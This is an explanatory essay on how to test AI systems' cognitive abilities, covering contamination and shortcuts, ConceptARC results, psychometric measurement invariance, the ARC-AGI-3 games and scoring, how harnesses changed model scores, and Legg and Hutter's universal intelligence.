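### Memory, similar questions and shortcuts

Language models' test scores can mislead for other reasons, since nobody writes rules for IQ questions into these models and they can do far more than complete sequences. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes several of these reasons in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 talk at the NeurIPS conference.

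A human test can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, which is called contamination. Even if the model has not seen a question, it may have seen enough similar ones to piece together an answer, which is called approximate retrieval. A model may also use a shortcut, such as a phrase that gives away the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

These problems need different checks. Questions written after the model's training rule out contamination, but the model may still have seen many similar ones. To check for retrieval, the tester has to change something that ordinary questions keep the same. To find a shortcut, the tester has to guess what it might be and write questions where it leads to the wrong answer. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which models' scores changed drastically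 when researchers reworded questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. Neither change should matter much to someone who can do the arithmetic.

### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

Mitchell's model for such checks is the investigation of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do sums, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

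The psychologist Oscar Pfungst considered another explanation, that the questioners were unintentionally giving Hans the answers. If so, Hans should fail when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst tested both conditions, and Hans failed in each. The horse had been stopping his taps when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

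Sending the trainer away was a sensible check, but it ruled out only one explanation. Researchers studying babies have also struggled to rule out other explanations. In 2007, a team reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was associated with the bouncing. The first team's lead author disputed this with new experiments. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, partly because conferences look down on work that repeats or extends earlier studies.

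She recommends six principles for testing machines:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in them.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
- Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
- Investigate how the system reaches its answers.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study the errors, and publish negative results.

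### ConceptARC

Mitchell's group applied several of these principles to ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet created in 2019 and that language models appeared to have mastered. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple concepts such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 88% on one set of ARC puzzles in 2024, which led to claims that models could reason abstractly as people do.

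*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on ConceptARC, a simpler version of ARC with 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the models' results with those of people from an earlier study. People saw the grids as pictures. The models received them once as pictures and once in the usual ARC format, as rows of numbers from 0 to 9 that each stand for a colour.

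The models had to give the finished grid and the rule in words. The team sorted the rules into three groups: intended rules used the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples but used something else, and incorrect rules did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours.

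The table shows the results for models that could also run Python code, with a medium amount of reasoning.

| Test-taker | Correct grids (numbers) | Correct grids (pictures) | Intended rule (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not known |

When the grids were given as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people. But according to Mitchell's summary, when the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of those from Claude, were based on unintended or incorrect rules.

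With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size. A tester who looked only at correct grids would therefore have underestimated the models' abstract reasoning with pictures and overestimated it in the other format.

A stated rule might not be the one the model used, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked, even when the grid was wrong. The comparison with people is less certain because the 90% figure for people leaves out about 19% of the rules they gave with correct grids, which the team could not classify. If none of those were intended rules, the human figure would be about 73%, close to the models'. That assumption is extreme, but the true difference could well be smaller than 20 points. Nobody has tested whether people would also notice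 accidental patterns if they had to work from numbers.

### Checking whether a test works the same way for both groups

ConceptARC's researchers read the rules one by one. Psychologists have a statistical method of checking for measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in both groups. In a simple version, the answer to question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, λ_i is the question's loading on it, α_i is the average answer of someone with an average level of the trait, and ε_i is random variation. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group, and reject invariance if they differ by more than chance would explain. If only the loadings match, the question is equally sensitive to the trait in both groups, but a higher average score in one group need not mean more of the trait.

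Sühr and colleagues examine a personality questionnaire item that asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. The item is supposed to measure open-mindedness, and its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. In GPT-4's answers, the item was almost as closely related to neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24. The 100 runs of one model may not be comparable to 470 people, but other ways of creating variation in the answers did not produce invariance either.

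Average scores can hide a model's tendency to agree with every statement. Personality questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score for one of them. A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 for the first and 1 for the second, for an average of 3. People's averages on these scales are typically between 2.9 and 3.7, so the model's score looks normal.

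Tests designed for people often fail to measure the same traits in language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question. In people, the figure was 9% to 16%. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with what the models did in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some pointed in the opposite direction.

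These results add to the evidence against using human personality and attitude tests on language models. A model cannot score highly in mathematics by agreeing with everything, so for tests of ability it is more useful to ask whether a high score on one test predicts high scores on others, as it does in people.

### Is there a general factor across models?

Scores on different ability tests correlate across language models, even more strongly than they do across people. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation between 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

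Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but this strong general factor does not by itself show that they have general intelligence in the same sense as people. Larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce such a factor. Similarly, children in a school who wear bigger shoes tend to know more words, because they are older. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Krakauer adds that companies design each model to improve on the last and aim at well-known benchmarks, which also makes scores rise together.

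Such a factor can still be useful for prediction. If nearly all models are general-purpose and differ mainly in size, a model that scores highly in mathematics will probably also do well in science. The prediction may fail when developers start to specialise. Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92% of the variation between eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% between four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. If the decline is real, a single benchmark score now predicts a model's other abilities less well than it did in 2023.

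Kearns tried to separate the abilities of AI models from their size by building a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, together with random error, determine benchmark scores. It predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than an earlier method that ignored measurement error. AI models may therefore have distinct abilities that tests can measure, but researchers have to identify them from data on AI models because the list of human abilities may not apply. Definitions of AGI that adapt human test batteries also face this problem.

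### Should AI researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for traits that matter in machines, some of which may have no human equivalent. They also point out that machines are easier to experiment on than people. A tester can reorder the answers and ask again, with no risk that the model remembers the first attempt, or give several models the same extra training before comparing them.

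*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) seems to take the opposite position. It recommends adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the previous answers. Questions that are far too easy or too hard for a model reveal little about it, so the computer mostly asks questions near the limit of the model's ability. Adaptive tests need fewer questions, and different tests that share some questions can be put on one scale. Without such a scale, it is hard to interpret the results of a medical system that scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another.

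The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues object to using human questionnaires and exams to measure human traits in machines, but they also want AI researchers to learn from the methods behind these tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) explicitly recommends the methods of human testing and warns against simply reusing the tests.

An adaptive test selects questions by difficulty, which psychologists measure by trying the questions on a sample of people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that there is no equivalent population of machines, because a programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. Difficulty ratings based on people's results are an unreliable substitute. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that roughly the same questions can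 be hard for language models and people, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests. Ratings based on current models would be better, although testers would have to update them as models change.

A human test can still be useful if its questions are worth answering in themselves, as contract law questions may be for a law firm. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of sound judgement without checking whether the two are correlated in machines.

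### Methods that work but are not human

Suspicion of high scores can also go too far and become what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A pocket calculator adds with electronic switches, which is nothing like how people add, but it would be odd to deny that it can add. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, warn that assumptions based on people, such as the idea that models must reason in ordinary language, may hold back better designs.

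Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules as different from what the puzzle's designers had in mind, but not as wrong. Like Ying and colleagues, they think models need to be human-like in some ways to work well with people, but this doesn't mean other methods fail.

To tell a real ability from a misleading pass, a tester can check whether the method works on new variants of the task. Suppose a row of three colours has the codes 2, 4 and 7. Claude's rule picks the second smallest number, 4, which is also the middle colour. If the tester swaps two colours to make the row 4, 2, 7, the rule still gives 4, but the middle colour is 2. For the same puzzle, o3 said to take the item at position n/2, rounded down, in a list of n items (counting from zero). Few people would put it that way, but the rule works for any colours and any row with a middle.

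Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment of this kind on GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They replaced the numbers in two sets of ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &, which should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzles. On the original ARC, the model's average score over two attempts fell from 79% to 65%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from 23% to 15%. The model's success therefore depended partly, but not mostly, on the usual numbers. Newer models score much higher with the usual numbers, and testers would need to repeat the experiment to see whether the gap has closed.

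A model's score can drop on the new version even if it was not using a shortcut on the original. The new version may have added some other difficulty, as Webb and colleagues argued about counting in shuffled alphabets, and rows of punctuation may be harder for language models to read. Giving people both versions helps show whether the new one is harder for them too.

Testers also have to decide how well a machine's success must carry over to other problems. Requiring near-perfect accuracy would be too strict, since people got 27% of the ConceptARC grids wrong and we don't take that as evidence that they cannot reason abstractly.

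Sometimes a method works on many kinds of task but relies on a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. The horse Clever Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was very good at reading faces. This let him answer questions about sums, clocks, playing cards and music, as long as he could see someone who knew the answer.

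## Is it fair to score machines by human efficiency, as ARC-AGI-3 does?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short video games without instructions. A system gets a high score if it works out the rules and wins in about as few moves as people need. This is a reasonable way to compare how much trial and error people and machines need, as long as the machine can keep what it has worked out from one move to the next. It is a poor measure of efficiency in general, because the score leaves out the computing power and money a system uses and everything it learned before the test.

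### Intelligence as efficient learning

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are the third generation of François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. ARC Prize summarises his definition of intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation.

Skill alone does not show intelligence. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played for ten years and the other learned it this morning. The beginner has learned much more efficiently, unless she already knew a very similar game.

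*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new games, accordingly counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, at least as efficiently as they do. This definition makes people the standard for both the range of skills and the efficiency of learning, but does not require a machine to think like a person.

To compare two learners, a tester has to know what each knew beforehand. Nobody can list everything a language model picked up from its training data, or everything an adult has learned in thirty years. Chollet's solution was to use puzzles that depend only on "core knowledge", a small set of ideas that psychologists think all people share. These include the idea that objects persist and move as wholes, simple geometry such as inside and outside, and basic arithmetic. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically acquire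 them by about age four. According to ARC Prize, limiting the puzzles this way also keeps the score from mostly reflecting the developers' cleverness, the problem with IQ tests for machines described earlier.

### Whom does core knowledge favour?

The restriction favours people over most machines because it excludes language and facts, a language model's greatest strengths, and keeps what every person has. *On the Measure of Intelligence* acknowledged this, aiming ARC at people and at AI systems meant to emulate "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". A theorem prover is not such a system, so a low ARC score would be weak evidence about its abilities.

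It seems fair for a test to assume knowledge of objects and containment, since every test has to assume some knowledge and most useful machines will have to deal with these features of the physical world. But this does not justify the way the foundation chose its games. The developers tried 414 candidate games on members of the public, about ten people per game, and considered only those that at least two people had completed. They revised games that people found too hard and rejected levels that random moves would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. ARC Prize describes its approach as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". This is a good way to find out what machines still cannot do, but it makes the gap between people and machines look larger than it would on games chosen without regard to who finds them easy.

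People also bring more than core knowledge to the games. The developers banned letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". But the games still have levels, and some have limited lives, fuel or a move counter. Adults who have played other video games may recognise these features at once.

Machines can have unfair prior knowledge too. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used ARC's usual code for colours, in which 3 means green. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code, so the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. The test puzzles are then no longer new to the model, so a high score is weaker evidence of efficient learning.

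The foundation responded by keeping most of the new games secret and making them different from the published ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

### How the games work

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The standard prompt for a model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

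*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game, ls20. The player carries a symbol around a maze and has to change it to match a target, for example by touching a marker that rotates it. Each move uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this, including that the goal is to match the target.

### How the score works

The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level that the agent completes, the score is

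S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An incomplete level scores 0. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but gives the maximum as 115% in its text.) Thinking does not count as an action, and neither does running code outside the game. If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

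| Agent's actions | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 115% (156% without the cap) |
| 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The last row is the paper's example, but it could not occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The agent that needs 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and would score 0.

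The score for a game is a weighted average across its levels, with later levels counting more. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails only the fifth level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average over all games.

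The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as people. Squaring can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose agent A completes all five levels but always takes twice the human number of actions, while agent B matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Without squaring, A would score 50% and B 40%, but squaring lowers A's score to 25% and leaves B's unchanged. An employer who needed the whole job done might well prefer A.

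### Why the foundation revised the human baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules within weeks, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons.

One problem was luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way of knowing which option would let them finish in the minimum number of actions. One lucky run could therefore set a standard that good play alone could not reach. The baseline is now the median player on each level.

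The foundation had also noticed that a player could easily beat the baseline on almost every level and still score less than 100% overall, because strong levels couldn't make up for a weak one. So it raised the cap on each level to 115%. ARC Prize puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. That is small on a scale of 100, but about equal to the 0.50% scored by the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

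An AI can now score 100% without matching the median human on every level, although ARC Prize still says that a score of 100% means it has matched or beaten the median human on all of them. In the five-level example, an agent that gets 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the fifth to reach 100% for the game, so it can take about 20% more actions than people on the hardest level.

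### How good are the people in the baseline?

The median covers only people who completed the level. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only six games had more than half of their players finish. In one game, bp35, two of 14 people finished, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the completion rate makes it plausible. Other benchmarks count the people who fail when setting the human reference score. *VISTA* (2026) reports that for AI GameStore,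 another set of games, this score is the median of everyone who played.

A baseline of successful players is reasonable for testing whether a machine learns as efficiently as a competent person, but it could mislead readers into thinking that a system scoring 60% is worse than most people.

The testing conditions may also have made people look less efficient than they are. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, on top of a fixed fee of $115 to $140, so they had a reason to play quickly and little reason to save moves. Someone who can press a key in half a second may try things that a moment's thought would rule out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) could help show how often this happens, because its 64 participants said what they were thinking as they played. The recordings cover 144 wins and 136,876 actions, or about 950 actions per win.

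### Should a model keep its earlier reasoning?

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This surprised OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing math problems and finished a Pokémon game. The company therefore examined the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, leaving the model with its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness removed the oldest moves too. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and use what the company calls compaction to summarise the older parts of a long conversation. With both features, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth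 as much text.

People in the testing centre remembered what they were thinking one move earlier. To be tested comparably, they would have to lose their memory after each move and work from a list of moves with brief notes. On this view, OpenAI had removed an unfair handicap.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, keeps comparisons fair. It also points out that its harness supplies all the information needed to win and leaves what to write down up to the model. It believes that a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions.

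The foundation worries most that people will build their own understanding of the games into a harness. One harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that such software reflects its designers' cleverness and does not carry over to new games.

That worry does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about ARC and which ChatGPT also uses. The argument from comparability is stronger, but the same interface can affect models differently. A model trained to think in private loses more when the harness discards its private reasoning than a model that writes its thoughts in its reply. Whether note-taking should be part of the test is also debatable. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but the human testers had no notepad and could rely on their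 memories.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows scores on the semi-private games at different settings for how much the model reasons.

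| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. More effort generally helped in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work out the game again on each move, but it made little difference with the adapter.

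The bottom row is odd because the adapter raised the model's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off, when the model should have had little or no private reasoning to lose. Some of the gain probably came from compaction, which preserves information about early moves. Surprisingly, the model also scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

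OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

However, that article's headline goes too far. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Keeping the reasoning is evidently necessary for a near-perfect score, but it was not enough for the older model. Astra did far better than its predecessor with either harness.

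ARC Prize now reports both results. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that run presumably used an adapter for Anthropic's models. If so, Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters.

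### Harnesses that give a model tools

Some harnesses do much more than restore memory. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write a program that imitates the game. The software checks the program against every move so far, searches inside it for a good plan, and carries out the plan until something unexpected happens. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software and 99.2% in Schema, where it used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

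Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments, but only with the right harness. They also tested Schema with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the search for plans, and 52.4% when the system no longer stopped after a failed prediction.

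Schema is also some evidence against ARC Prize's view that specially built harnesses don't transfer to other tasks. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. But Schema's ARC result comes from ARC's own public games, which ARC Prize does not accept for official scores because anyone can design a system around them.

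People in the human study could not write programs or run a search, so Schema's score and the human baseline come from different conditions. The Schema result is still useful to a company that wants to know what a model can do with good tools. A model with memory but no extra tools is the closest match to the human testers, and of the harnesses described here, the Provider Adapter comes nearest to that.

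### Numbers or pictures?

People see the games as coloured pictures, but the official harness gives a model the grid as text. ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information. That may be true, but a person who received the grid as 4,096 numbers after every move would find the games much harder.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well models do. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions. When it received the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and did not reach the goal. When it received a picture of the grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 when it also had a description of the layout, and six when it could write code.

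ARC Prize concluded that perception and the text format do not limit leading models, because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly mastered one game in that format with the Duke harness. That result shows that a model can handle the format with the right harness, but the format could still make the games harder for a model without one.

Banwait's evidence is also thin, because the experiment was a single trial of one model on one easy level. Banwait also built a full agent that can receive a computed summary of the objects and layout on the screen. Its average efficiency on the public games was 59.4% without the summary and 63.5% with it, a much smaller gain than the first experiment would suggest. Pictures also aren't always better for models, since those tested on ConceptARC did far better with numbers. A fairer procedure would test each model with both formats and report both scores, as ARC Prize now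 does with harnesses.

### What should count as efficiency?

The foundation considered several resources a learner might use, including data, time, computing and risk, and chose to count only actions. It argues that counting actions penalises systems that try everything, and works for both people and machines. Actions are also close to what Chollet meant by experience, since each one gives the player one more observation. The number of actions matters most where trying things is expensive or dangerous, as in a chemistry laboratory or with a robot near people.

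An action count covers only what a system learns during the game, leaving out a model's training and anything a person learned before the test. It also leaves out thinking between moves. A model can simulate thousands of moves in its own copy of the game before making one, and it will get the same score as if it had seen the answer immediately. People plan ahead in their heads too, so this is hardly cheating, but a computer can do far more of it.

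Astra beat people on actions, but people appear more efficient when the measure is money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78 before bonuses. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, including the $5 bonus. By this estimate, Astra cost about ten times as much as people. The real difference is probably smaller, because people would finish fewer of the harder semi-private games. Prices also depend on wages and on what AI companies decide to charge, so a price cut could make a model look more efficient without any change in how it learns.

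ARC Prize also estimates the brain's energy use. At 20 watts, a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. ARC Prize regards this as a closer comparison with AI. But the price of a model run also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, while the figure for the brain covers only energy. A proper comparison would need the electricity used by the model, which ARC Prize does not give. We would also have to decide whether to count learning before the test. At 20 watts, the brain of a thirty-year-old has used about 5,300 kilowatt-hours since birth. Training a large model takes far more, but the same model then serves millions of users.

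The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Time is easy to record, but it has a weakness as a measure of intelligence because the same model finishes sooner on faster chips.

Another option is to limit every system to the same resources and measure how much it achieves. ARC Prize's competition on the website Kaggle does this by giving each entry one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Under those limits, Banwait's agent scored 16.53% on hidden games, compared with 1.21% for the winner of the competition's first stage. Commercial models with no such limits were already close to 100% on the semi-private games. Both results are correct, but they measure progress under different conditions.

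### What a near-perfect score does not show

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even when they won. The foundation now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

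ARC-AGI-3 caps its scores, so it can barely measure progress beyond human efficiency. A system that needs half as many actions as people scores about the same as one that just matches them. A chess rating scale that ended at the best human player would have the same limitation.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize says the games are narrow in scope and format, have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It is considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

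A critic could object that the foundation is inconsistent. When scores were low, it presented the gap as proof that AGI had not arrived, and described its human data as "the receipt". Now that scores are high, it says that they prove little. The position is consistent if matching people on the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, which is the reverse of how Turing regarded his test. An AI that could acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do would surely learn these games, but a system that learns them may be unable to learn nursing or management.

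The low scores were weaker evidence than the foundation suggested, though. Even if a general AI must be able to pass the test, a failure counts against a system only when the test gave it a fair chance. Some of the early failures came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

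## Can general intelligence be defined and tested without reference to humans?

General intelligence can be defined mathematically without mentioning people. The best-known definition scores an agent on how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and it depends on how much weight each environment gets, which can't be decided by mathematics alone. Researchers have used the same ideas to build tests that apply equally to people and machines, but so far these tests have covered only narrow kinds of problems.

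### Agents, environments and rewards

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ scores were unsuitable because they compare a person with a population, and the population of machines changes whenever the technology does. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

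An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game, a maze or a market. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Because many agents cannot understand language, rewards take the place of instructions, as food does in animal training.

In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. The agent earns a dollar if it guesses correctly and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

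The result of agent π in environment μ is the total reward it can expect:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The definition includes only environments where this total can never exceed 1, so all results are on the same scale. Legg and Hutter also considered making later rewards count less by a fixed percentage per round. At 5% per round, an agent would have little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such limit, some tasks require planning further ahead.

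### Weighting environments by simplicity

The definition covers every environment a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1 to 4, and gives 58 when k is 5. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10 because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter regard this preference for simplicity as part of intelligence, and their weighting rewards agents that have it.

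They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it. A typical random string of that length has a very high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

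Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter check that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment among many and not an especially simple one. A basic learning program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, and it improves if it uses more of its history or plans further ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment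 consistent with its experience, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

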